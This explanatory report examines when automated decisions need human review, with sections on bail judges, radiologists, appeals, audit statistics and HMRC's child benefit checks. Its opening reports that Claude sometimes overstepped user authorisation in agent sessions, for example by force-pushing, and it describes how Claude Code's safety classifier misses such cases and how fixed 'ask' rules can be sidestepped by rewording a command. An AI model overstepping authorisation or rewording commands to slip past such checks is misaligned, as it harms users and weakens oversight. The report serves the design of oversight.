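In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push,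 which overwrites the history of the shared code.

In those figures, a quick first stage blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed only 6.6% of overreaching ones. A slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first one flags, cut false blocks to 0.4% but let more overreaching actions through.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of auto mode, found that it missed 81% of dangerous actions in tasks chosen to be ambiguous.

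The August experiment should be read with caution because Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had none of their own code at stake, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose company could lose its database. The published results don't include how often the testers refused harmless commands, and a tester who refused everything would catch every dangerous command. In a blog post, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompting, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation.

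Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The flagged sessions were not a random sample, and people who choose auto mode may do different work from people who don't.

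The evidence is strong that a stream of routine prompts is a poor safeguard, but weaker on whether the classifier is good enough to replace a careful person. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### When the classifier hands over to a person

When the classifier blocks a command, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task, so most blocks never reach a person. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it fails closed by ending the session.

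If false blocks were independent, a 0.4% rate would rarely trigger these limits. A session would need about 5,000 actions to collect twenty false blocks, and any given run of three actions would all be wrongly blocked about once in 16 million. In practice, false blocks cluster, for instance when a company's own storage is missing from the list of trusted places. Three blocks in a row therefore usually mean either that the settings are wrong or that the agent keeps trying something it shouldn't, and a person can help with both.

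Users can also require a person's approval for particular actions. Anthropic's settings guide describes "ask" rules, which Claude Code applies before the classifier and which always prompt the user. The guide warns that a rule for commands beginning with "git push" won't match the same push written with an option between the two words. Anyone who uses fixed rules to send cases to people should check for other ways to carry out the same action.

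### Bail judges and radiologists

Clicking through prompts is dull work, and the testers had little reason to care. Most bail judges did no better, even though they have training, legal duties and a defendant in front of them.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large American city where an algorithm scores each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again and recommends release or detention. The judge makes the final decision. NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), reports that judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

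A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one of equal skill, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that group with the 80% whom the algorithm scored as least risky. Some of the algorithm's 80% had been kept in jail and so had no outcome to measure, which is the selective-labels problem again. But the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from similar defendants whom other judges had released.

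On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that the sample contained only 62 judges, so the group that beat the algorithm was about six people.

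The better judges had no more experience than the others. Both groups used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way, but they differed in how they used facts it lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, and became stricter with low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

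*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse on average than the better of the two alone. The effect of combining them depended mainly on which was better alone. In one experiment on identifying fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people were 55% accurate, and people advised by the AI were 69% accurate. In another, on classifying bird photographs, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

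These were mostly short experiments, and in nearly all of them the person made the final decision on every case. An organisation can also divide the cases between the AI and people. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied this option with professional radiologists. Showing them the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. Unless those mistakes can be corrected, the best design sends each case to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and only rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

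*Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) describes a more encouraging example, a British breast screening trial in which AI replaced the second of the two people who normally read each scan. Performance was equal, and human reading fell by 46%. A radiologist remained accountable throughout, so the trial supports removing one reader but provides little evidence about removing both.

Since a few people improve on the system's decisions and many make them worse, an organisation should measure its own reviewers. It can send a random half of the cases in the review band to people, apply the automatic default to the rest, and compare the total cost of errors and reviews. Override rates are a poor substitute because they don't show why reviewers agree with the system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in a hospital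 system that used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings and others accepted nearly all of them, so the decision depended partly on who was on duty.

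### What the reviewer should see

The studies of judges and radiologists suggest that reviewers are most useful when they have information the system didn't have. A fraud reviewer who can phone the customer may improve on the score, but one who sees only the fields that went into the score will mostly repeat the system's decision or add noise to it.

Many permission prompts give the reviewer less information than the system has. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most common kind, which shows a raw command on a single line, also gives users the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. A useful prompt would show what the command will change and whether the user can undo it. It may also need to show earlier steps, since a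 harmless-looking action can be the last step of a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests a screen that links each request to what the agent has already done.

Showing reviewers the system's recommendation is a separate choice, and it can affect their decisions as well as their knowledge. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. Recommendations to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the predictions of risk had not changed. The results are consistent with judges feeling safer from blame for a mistake when they have followed the recommendation. An organisation that wants a second opinion should therefore ask for the reviewer's verdict before showing the system's.

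Reviewers also need to find out how their cases ended. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that only ten had told participants the right answers as they worked. When people got explanations from the AI but no such feedback, the person and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both, the pair tended to do better, although the estimate was uncertain. None of the studies had varied feedback deliberately, so the difference may have another cause. But feedback is easy to provide. If a reviewer approves a payment and the cardholder later disputes it, the company can send the dispute to that reviewer as well as to the team that trains the model.

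### Appeals

An appeal brings in information from the person who usually knows most about the case. That person can appeal only if they know about the decision, so the first requirement is notice. The notice should state what the system blocked, when, how to object and by what date, and it should go somewhere the person will see it. A letter to an old address won't help a family that has moved, and a wrong address may be the reason the system stopped its payment.

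The notice should also give a reason that the person can check. If it says "Our records show that you left the country on 3 March and did not return", the claimant can send a boarding pass to show otherwise, whereas "Your claim did not meet our criteria" gives them nothing specific to dispute. The specific reason reveals a fact about one case but not the threshold or the weight of each signal, which a fraudster would want to know. If the fact itself is sensitive, such as the discovery that two accounts share a device, the organisation may have to give a broader reason and let the reviewer see the rest.

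According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code lists recently denied actions and shows the rule behind a denial, such as "Production Deploy". The user can read the rule and mark the action for another try. A specific instruction such as "force-push this branch" overrides many of the rules, but a general one such as "clean up the repo" doesn't. No instruction overrides the strictest rules, which by default cover sending private data outside the organisation.

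This works because the user normally has authority over the code at risk. A payment company needs evidence that a thief would find hard to supply before it unblocks a card, because a thief would say the payment is genuine just as the real customer would.

Claude Code also blocks an action when the classifier returns no usable verdict, but it leaves that block off the list of denials and shows a different message. The distinction is useful because the user has no verdict to dispute when the check itself failed. An organisation should still count both kinds of block, or a broken system will appear to block less than usual.

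Someone other than the original decision-maker should hear the appeal. If a person made the first decision, a colleague can hear it. If software made it, running the same model on the same record will give much the same answer, so the appeal needs a person or at least new evidence. A human reviewer needs the authority to reverse the decision and enough time to review the case, which a target of 55 cases a day may not allow. Some places legally require human review of certain decisions, but these safeguards make sense even where the law doesn't require them.

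Time limits should apply to both sides of an appeal. Suppose a welfare agency stops payments of $200 a week, an appeal takes six weeks, and half of all appeals succeed. For every 100 appeals, the agency withholds $60,000 from 50 eligible households and repays it after their rent was due. If it kept paying during appeals, it would pay $60,000 to 50 ineligible households and might recover part of it. Continuing to pay looks better on these figures, but it also gives ineligible people a reason to appeal. If another 100 of them did so, the overpayment would rise to $180,000. Deciding appeals in two weeks would cut all these amounts by two-thirds, so hiring more people to hear appeals may do more good than changing who bears the cost of the delay.

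A review deadline has little effect unless missing it has a consequence. If a false allow would cause only small or recoverable harm, the block can end when the deadline passes. Otherwise, the case can go to a manager with the delay on record.

A successful appeal may reveal an error that affects many people. If a claimant shows that a travel record omitted a return flight, the agency should look for every other claim that relied on the same data feed, including those of people who never appealed. It should also expect appeals to arrive in bursts, because one faulty feed can block thousands of people on the same day. A team sized for an average week will take months to answer that many appeals.

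### Keeping people able to decide

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes a problem with leaving people only the cases a machine can't handle. Those are usually the hardest cases, so people need more skill than before, yet they no longer do the routine work that built and maintained that skill. Experienced staff may manage for some years on what they learned earlier, but their successors will never have had the practice.

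Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, try to include this loss in the decision to automate. Their method, from a research lab at the bank Santander, scores each job from 0 to 1 for the knowledge that automation would destroy:

score = 0.4 × (1 − how far the knowledge can be written down) + 0.3 × how irreversible its loss would be + 0.3 × how critical the job is

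Under this method, a person should keep any job that scores 0.70 or more. By default, the score rises by 0.03 a year as staff lose practice. The method's example of a senior role scores about 0.56 today, which is low enough to automate, but in five years it would reach 0.71 and should then stay with a person. A decision to automate may therefore need review long before anything goes visibly wrong.

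The method also measures how much of the working time in a whole process is automated, and gives a warning at 80%. Each step may be safe to automate on its own, but the combined automation can leave nobody able to run the process by hand.

The weights and the yearly increase reflect the judgement of one lab's experts, and the jobs are stylised examples, so the scores are more useful for starting a discussion than settling one. The rule that removes the warning when a regulator requires a person somewhere in the process looks mistaken, because a person who approves nearly everything by habit satisfies the regulator without keeping much skill.

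A more direct remedy is to give reviewers some ordinary cases. The payment company could send its ten reviewers 25 randomly chosen payments a day that the system would have decided alone, which would take 5% of their time. The reviewers would stay familiar with normal payments, and new staff could learn on cases of ordinary difficulty. The company could also mix in a few old cases with known answers to check whether reviewers are still attentive, as the August experiment did with its dangerous commands.

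Even well-practised reviewers can't handle every payment when the scoring system fails. In a one-day outage, 10,000 payments would arrive and the team could decide 500, so the outage would create 20 days of work. The company needs the simple backup rule from the first table for most payments, and a list that shows reviewers the largest or most urgent ones first. It should test this by switching off the scoring for an hour on a quiet day, while it still has people who remember how to do the work by hand.

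## How much audit evidence justifies automatic decisions

When a fraud model gives a payment a 1% chance of being fraudulent, that figure is the model's own estimate. Whether a system may act on it without a person should depend on audits of randomly chosen cases, which provide evidence from outside the model.

A system can do well on a test and still lack the evidence to justify automatic decisions. *VERA-8B* (2026) describes a system that looks for signs of audit risk in company filings. It decided 258 of 310 test filings without a person and got five of those wrong. That is an error rate of about 2%, but the result is also compatible with a true rate of about 4%. To get permission to decide automatically, the system had to meet a separate, demanding statistical standard. It failed, so it received no certificate.

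### Counting clean audits

Suppose a team will let a system allow payments automatically if fewer than 2% of the allowed payments are fraudulent. It audits a random sample of them and finds no fraud. If the true rate were 2%, each audit would have a 98% chance of coming up clean, and n audits in a row would all be clean with probability 0.98ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that probability has to be 5% or less. The number of clean audits needed is

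n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)

rounded up, where α is the error limit and δ is the accepted risk of approving a system that is over the limit.

| Error limit | Clean audits needed | Clean audits needed if half the limit is reserved for change |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Dividing 3 by the limit gives roughly the number of audits needed. The last column allows for the possibility that the error rate has risen since the audited cases. If the team reserves one percentage point of its 2% limit for such a rise, the audits have to show that the past rate was below 1%, which takes 299 audits.

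Each error found in a sample of audits raises the highest error rate compatible with that sample. McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures that accountants use, gives this rate for 150 audits as 2.0% with no errors, 3.2% with one and 4.2% with two. To stay under a 2% limit, a team needs 236 audits if it wants to tolerate one error and 313 if it wants to tolerate two. It has to choose the number of audits in advance, because finding an error at audit 100 and then continuing until the figures look acceptable gives a bad system extra chances to pass.

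Auditing too few decisions can also lead to good systems being rejected. A system with a true error rate of 1%, half the 2% limit, has a 22% chance of getting through 149 audits without an error. With 1,000 audits and up to 12 errors permitted, its chance of approval rises to about 80%, while a system with a 2% error rate still has less than a 5% chance of approval.

Random audits are impractical for very rare harms. In the earlier example of a command that could destroy data worth 1,000,000, the chance of harm had to be below 4 in a million, and showing that would take about 749,000 clean audits. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines the same problem in safety tests of AI models. A clean run of 520 test prompts is only 1.3 times as likely when the true rate of harm is 0.05% as when it is 0.1%, so it barely helps distinguish the two rates.

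Kaur's remedy is a test on which safe and unsafe systems behave very differently. If skilled testers can make an unsafe model misbehave in 90% of attempts and a safe one in 10%, one failed attempt to do so is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean ordinary prompts. For a system that screens an AI agent's commands, the team can plant dangerous commands, as Anthropic did in its August experiment, and measure how many the system catches. The team still has to estimate how often such commands occur in real work.

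### Deng's procedure

The calculation is harder for a live fraud system because the team compares many thresholds, waits for labels and has to decide again every day. In August 2026, Deng published a procedure for fraud teams that deals with all three problems.

The team starts with a fixed scoring model and a list of candidate thresholds, up to 40 for allowing and 40 for blocking. Each threshold defines a region, such as all payments that score 0.04 or less. The system then selects each case for audit with the same known probability. Deng counts audits of payments decided automatically as part of the review workload because they add work, while auditing a payment that a reviewer would have seen anyway does not.

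The team can use only labels it has already received. Before it looks at the errors, it also decides how many days of audits to pool, so that it can't choose the period that makes the system look best.

Deng then calculates an upper bound on each region's past error rate from the number of audits and errors. This bound has to be stricter than the simple one above because a team that tests 80 candidate regions every day has many chances to approve a bad one by luck. Deng therefore divides the 5% risk among all the candidates and decision days. Under a 2% limit with 40 candidates for each action, the number of error-free audits required rises from 149 to 390 on the first day and 781 on the 52nd.

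Finally, the team adds an allowance for the age of the evidence. It multiplies the largest daily rise in the error rate that it is prepared to assume by the average age of the labels. A region qualifies for automatic decisions only if

upper bound on the past error rate + daily allowance × average age ≤ error limit

The team applies this test separately to allow and block decisions, each with its own limit, and automates the widest region that passes for each. If no region passes for one type, people make those decisions. If the allow and block regions overlap, the system keeps the allow region and no longer blocks automatically.

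Because of the allowance, collecting more data can weaken the case for automation. In this invented example, the team audits 20 decisions a day in the region and finds no errors. Labels take three days to arrive, and the team allows for the error rate to rise by 0.02 percentage points a day. For simplicity, the table uses the ordinary 95% bound.

| Days of audits pooled | Audits | Bound on past error rate | Average age of labels | Allowance for age | Total |
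|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 2.95% | 5 days | 0.10% | 3.05% |
| 10 | 200 | 1.49% | 7.5 days | 0.15% | 1.64% |
| 40 | 800 | 0.37% | 22.5 days | 0.45% | 0.82% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.15% | 52.5 days | 1.05% | 1.20% |

Five days of audits are too few for a 2% limit. Beyond about 40 days, each extra day raises the allowance more than it lowers the bound.

### One day's decision

Deng gives a sample record from IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of online payments. The candidate region was all payments scoring 0.0373 or less. Of the 6,643 audited and labeled payments in that region, 85 (1.28%) were fraudulent. The upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the system could allow these payments automatically. No region qualified for automatic blocking. The correction for testing many candidates raised the bound considerably; for one threshold and one decision, the same formula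 gives about 1.65%.

Of the 3,267 payments received that day, the system allowed 2,777 and sent 490 to reviewers. Reviewers also audited 308 of the allowed payments, bringing the total to 798 reviews, or 24.4% of the day's payments. The dataset's labels show that 41 of the allowed payments (1.48%) were fraudulent, though a real team would not have known this on the day.

This approval assumed that nothing had changed since the audits, which were 15.2 days old on average. The bound was 0.094 percentage points below the limit, so allowing for a change of 0.007 points a day would have disqualified the region. A narrower region might still have passed.

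### Why somebody has to assume something about change

Deng proves that no procedure can avoid such an assumption. Imagine two versions of today with the same past labels, scores and audits. In one, every payment the system allows today is legitimate, and in the other, every one is fraudulent. The team can't tell the two apart until today's labels arrive, so any rule it follows will lead to the same decision in both. Past labels therefore can't guarantee anything about the current error rate without some assumption about how much outcomes can change.

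Past labels are still the best evidence a team has, but someone must also estimate how fast the error rate could plausibly rise and take responsibility for that estimate. The estimate needn't assume the absurd case in which every payment allowed in a day is fraudulent. Monitoring the scores for changes can't replace this judgement, because fraud can rise while the scores look the same if thieves learn to imitate ordinary customers.

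The figure is hard to set. Deng suggests using a policy limit, past variation or a range of stress values, but the attempt to derive it from past variation failed because the datasets' histories contained too few audits. The typical upper bound on the change from one period to the next was 8 to 16 times the entire error limit.

The overall fraud rate gives a rough idea of how fast fraud could plausibly rise. In the online payments, it rose from 2.8% in the first six weeks to 4.3% in the next four. If fraud in the sample record's region grew by the same proportion from 1.28%, it would rise by about 0.02 percentage points a day, or 1% of the limit. An allowance of zero therefore looks optimistic.

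A larger allowance prevents more wrong approvals but also means fewer safe regions are approved. Deng simulated regions whose error rate was slightly over the limit. In the worst set-ups, the procedure wrongly approved such a region almost every time with no allowance, 61% of the time with half the correct allowance and 4% of the time with the correct one. Setting the allowance at one and a half times the correct value nearly eliminated wrong approvals, but it cut the approval rate for safe regions from 29.5% to 1.2%.

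A daily allowance covers gradual change, but a supplier can replace a model overnight. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether language models favoured some founders over others when choosing start-ups to invest in. It audited four models in September 2025. A year later, two had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth kept its name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. Suppliers gave between zero and six months' notice of changes.

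Facchini's advice for bias audits also applies to audits of error rates. It is to record the model version with every response and to repeat the audit when the model changes instead of on a fixed date. If the team has kept the inputs of its randomly audited cases, it can run the new model on them and count the errors, provided that the supplier didn't train the model on those cases.

### What happened on three datasets

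Deng tested the procedure on the online payments, two days of European card payments, and Bitcoin transactions with labels for illicit activity. The limit for fraud or illicit activity among allowed cases was 0.1% for the card payments and 2% for the other two. The table shows the average share of cases the system could decide alone.

| Allowance per period, as a share of the error limit | Online payments (period: a day) | Card payments (period: an hour) | Bitcoin transactions (period: a time step) |
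|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| 0.5% | 71.1% | 56.5% | 77.9% |
| 1% | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
| 5% | 0% | 0.3% | 26.9% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The columns can't be compared with each other, because a rise of 1% of the limit in an hour is much faster than the same rise in a day. The values fall steeply within each column. At a rate of change of about 1% of the limit a day, as suggested by the online payments' history, the system could decide only 53% of those payments without a person.

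With no allowance, the average error rate among allowed cases stayed under the limit on all three datasets, but only narrowly for Bitcoin (1.93% against a 2% limit). In about a fifth of the Bitcoin periods, the batch's error rate exceeded the limit. Deng's guarantee holds only if the allowance is large enough. It covers the underlying error rate, so individual batches can still exceed the limit by chance.

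The system could automate between 33% and 95% of card payments, depending on which cases the audit happened to pick. People reviewed 46% of card payments on average, but in the worst 5% of hours they had to review every one, so staffing for the average would have led to a long queue.

The amount of automation also depended on the quality of the scores. When Deng replaced the scoring model with a simpler one, automation with no allowance fell to 35.6% for online payments, 52.7% for card payments and 36.4% for Bitcoin. The simpler model separated good cases from bad ones less well, so smaller regions met the limit.

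Auditing more cases can reduce reviewers' total work, up to a point. On the online payments dataset, with labels arriving after three days, people had to review 27.0% of cases at an audit rate of 5%, 23.2% at 10%, 29.5% at 20% and 37.6% at 30%. (Deng's main results give 24.1% for the 10% rate, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) At 5%, the team had too little evidence to automate as much as it could have. Above 10%, the extra audits took more time than they saved. On the other two datasets, which had no label delay, the workload was lowest at an audit rate of 20%.

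When labels arrive late, the team has fewer usable audits, and those audits are older. On the card payment data, with 10% audited, the procedure could approve a region 25.4% of the time when labels arrived immediately, but 2.9% when they took seven hours. On the Bitcoin data, with 20% audited, a delay of seven time steps cut automation from 75.3% to 42.4%.

These delays are short compared with the 120 days a cardholder may have to dispute a charge. If a team waited that long and pooled 25 days of audits, its labels would be 132 days old on average. An allowance of 1% of the limit per day would use up the whole limit, and no number of clean audits could justify automation. A team whose labels arrive slowly should ask investigators to check audited payments within days, even though their verdicts will sometimes be wrong.

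Deng also compared the procedure with a simpler one that used the same audits but had no allowance for age. The simpler procedure needed less human review on every dataset, by 0.9 percentage points for online payments, 7.2 for card payments and 1.7 for Bitcoin. The allowance was set to zero in this comparison, so the difference more likely comes from how the two procedures calculate their bounds than from the allowance for old evidence, which is Deng's explanation. A team that intends to leave the allowance at zero gains little from the more elaborate procedure.

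### Permission to block

An audit of allowed payments measures false allows but not false blocks, so automatic blocking needs separate approval. Deng allowed at most 5% of blocked cases to be legitimate, and automatic blocking qualified only on the Bitcoin data.

Even a perfect model would have failed on the card payments. It would block only frauds, and the data contained just 346 after the model's training period. Auditing 20% of those would give about 69 clean audits, but a 5% limit requires at least 154 with Deng's correction for multiple candidates. The online payments contained more than 12,000 frauds in the test period alone, so a shortage of audits is unlikely to explain the failure there. Probably no range of scores had a low enough share of legitimate payments.

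Automatic blocking will usually be even harder to justify in a live system than in Deng's datasets, because those had a label for every case, while blocked cases in a live system usually have none. A team should expect to have enough evidence to allow cases automatically well before it has enough to block them automatically.

That order suits a welfare agency but is awkward for a system that screens an AI agent's commands. But if a false block causes only a short delay, the limit on false blocks can be much higher. At a limit of 20%, 14 clean audits are enough for a single test at 95% confidence.

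### A failed stress test and other limits

Deng also ran a stress test on a million synthetic applications for bank accounts, with the rules fixed in advance. The prediction was that automation would fall to zero once the allowance reached 10% of the limit per month. But the system still decided 99.2% of applications alone, and the prediction failed in all ten runs.

The failure doesn't show that the procedure approved something unsafe. The labels were only about a month old, so the allowance used up about a tenth of the limit, and the bound on past errors was low enough to leave plenty of room for it. Deng concludes that no single rate of change can be the threshold for handing over to people in every system, because its effect depends on the age and strength of the evidence for each region.

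Only 1.3% of the applications in the test period were fraudulent, so a system that allowed every application would have met the 2% limit. An error limit above the base rate of fraud is a very weak test of the scoring model. Before granting permission, a team should compare the limit with the error rate it would get by allowing everything.

For the main results, Deng simulated the audits and label delays on public datasets, one of them from a 2019 competition, and had already used the same data to develop the procedure. No real analysts took part, so the study doesn't show how their mistakes would affect the evidence. It is good evidence that the calculation can work and that automation is very sensitive to the allowance, but the percentages are a poor forecast for any particular company.

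### Testing once before launch

Deng's procedure makes a new decision every period. A simpler alternative is to test the system once, before launch. Cho and Sun (2026) developed such a method in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* for AI answers that go out without a person checking them, and tried it on questions about financial reports. One model wrote an answer, a second scored it, and the first could revise it up to nine times.

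Cho and Sun allowed at most 5% of the released answers to be wrong. They first relied on the second model's confidence alone, releasing an answer once it had received several high scores in a row. When they required three or five scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95, they released 77–87% of the answers, but 5.7–8.2% of those released were wrong. When they required perfect scores, they met the limit but released at most 1.3% of the answers.

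One method tests candidate rules for releasing answers automatically, each combining a minimum score with a maximum number of attempts. Experts judge a sample of the answers each rule would release. A statistical test, corrected for the number of rules, then determines which rules are approved, and the system uses the approved rule that releases the most answers. If no rule passes, people handle everything.

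With 1,000 expert judgements, the system could release an average of 2.5% of the answers. With 5,000 judgements and the same models, it could release 24.2%. In both cases, about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. In 27 of 30 trials with 1,000 judgements, there was too little evidence to approve any rule, even though the rule that the method eventually chose was already good enough. Probably fewer than 130 of the 1,000 judgements were relevant to that rule, and most concerned answers that other rules would have released.

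In Cho and Sun's simulations, a rule with an error rate five percentage points below the limit needed 600 judgements for a 90% chance of reaching the target level of automation. A rule one point below needed 16,300. The number of judgements needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin below the limit, so a better model can greatly reduce the amount of auditing.

The method needs no allowance for the age of the audit evidence, but only because it assumes the tasks and models stay the same after launch. That may be reasonable for questions about financial reports, at least until a supplier changes one of the models, but it is a poor assumption for fraud because thieves change their tactics.

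A team can also collect new evidence instead of allowing for the age of the old evidence. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps requesting labels for a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate. When the bound rises above the limit, the system hands decisions to people. This works only if labels come back quickly, as they do when an engineer checks a sample of an AI agent's commands on the same day.

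## Moving from pilot to full scale and monitoring for failure

An audit's results apply only to the process it tested, and organisations often change a process when they expand it. HMRC, the UK tax authority, changed its child benefit checks when it expanded them in 2025, and thousands of eligible families lost payments as a result.

### How HMRC's child benefit checks went wrong

About 6.9 million UK families receive child benefit, and most claimants who move abroad lose the right to it. HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so wrong payments can continue for years. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find these cases using Home Office travel records.

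In a pilot from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants to the Home Office, which identified those who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The travel data was known to include people who booked a flight but never boarded it, and to cover only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry appeared to still be abroad. Experienced staff therefore checked payroll tax records for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC opened enquiries into 3,656 of the remaining cases, suspended those payments at once and asked for proof of residence. It found 61% of these claimants ineligible.

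The process changed in several ways when HMRC expanded it in August 2025, and again when HMRC restarted it in March 2026:

| | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout | 2026 restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel data | Flights, past 12 months | Flights, past five years | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel trains |
| Employment check | Before the enquiry | Moved to the end | Before the enquiry |
| Payment suspended | At once | At once | After a month without a reply |
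| Questions on first form | 14 | 73 for travellers to most of Europe | 15 |
| New enquiries | 3,656 in ten months | Up to 5,240 a week | 50 a week, later 100 |

HMRC moved the employment check because the experienced staff it had planned to use weren't available in time, and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. Nobody planned the longer look-back. The share of claimants with a match was about the same as in the pilot, so HMRC noticed the longer look-back only after the rollout had begun.

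The order of events also weakened outside scrutiny. HMRC presented the pilot's results to a cross-government board in April 2025 and decided at a staff workshop in May to move the check. It received final approval in July without telling the board about the change. The board's remit was data sharing, so HMRC had no duty to tell it. But by the time of final approval, HMRC had decided not to use the process that produced the board's evidence.

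By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. They included people who had cancelled a trip because of illness, and families from Northern Ireland who had flown home to Dublin and crossed the land border.

### Which cases the percentages count

The pilot's 61% is based only on cases that remained after the employment check, whereas in the rollout HMRC suspended payments first and ran a simplified check later. To compare the pilot with the rollout, the National Audit Office counted all the matches that HMRC investigated, including those cleared by the employment check. The last row below applies the pilot's original method to the same figures.

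| | Pilot | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the employment check | 527 | 5,327 |
| Left after the check | 3,656 | 18,467 |
| Found ineligible by April 2026 | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Ineligible share of matches investigated | 54% | 38% |
| Ineligible share of matches left after the check | 61% | 49% |

The fall from 54% to 38% is the fairest comparison of how well the matching found ineligible people. But the fall in the precision of the suspensions, from 61% to 38%, is the one that matters to families.

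Dropping the employment check can explain only part of the decline. If HMRC had skipped it in the pilot and changed nothing else, 54% of the suspensions would still have been justified. HMRC attributes the rest to its decision in autumn 2025 to let claimants confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which probably led it to accept some ineligible people. The longer look-back may also have added weak matches. Because HMRC changed several things at once, nobody can say how much each contributed.

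### What the software did and what staff did

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not automate the decisions to open an enquiry, suspend a payment or end a claim. Software matched the records, then staff suspended each payment by hand, following guidance and considering circumstances such as a request for more time. Staff also read claimants' evidence before deciding on eligibility. They carried out the later employment check too, and payments resumed automatically for the 5,327 people it cleared.

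HMRC's process was not strictly a block-or-allow system, but it failed in the way such a system can, because the person making the suspension no longer had an employment record to compare with the travel match. Adding a person to each decision would not have fixed this, because a person was already making them.

### Early outcomes that misled

HMRC's published results changed repeatedly over the following year. In January, HMRC told MPs that it had restored 17,048 payments, 71% of the total, and found just under 5% of claimants ineligible, with the rest undecided (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*). In March, it corrected the figures to about 13,700 eligible claimants and 9,600 ineligible. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) explains that the earlier data had wrongly included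 cases that HMRC had assessed but never opened.

Correcting that mistake did not make the early figures a good guide to the final result. In a September letter to MPs, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), gave corrected figures for each month:

| | Closed cases | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,000 | 19% |
| December 2025 | 13,800 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 18,100 | 27% |
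| February 2026 | 23,300 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 23,700 | 39% |

Eligible families replied quickly because they wanted their money back, while many ineligible claimants never replied. HMRC closed the cases of those who didn't reply only after the deadline. The 8% in December was therefore correct for the cases closed by then, but it was only about a fifth of the final share. The share fell slightly from its February peak as some claimants successfully challenged the decision.

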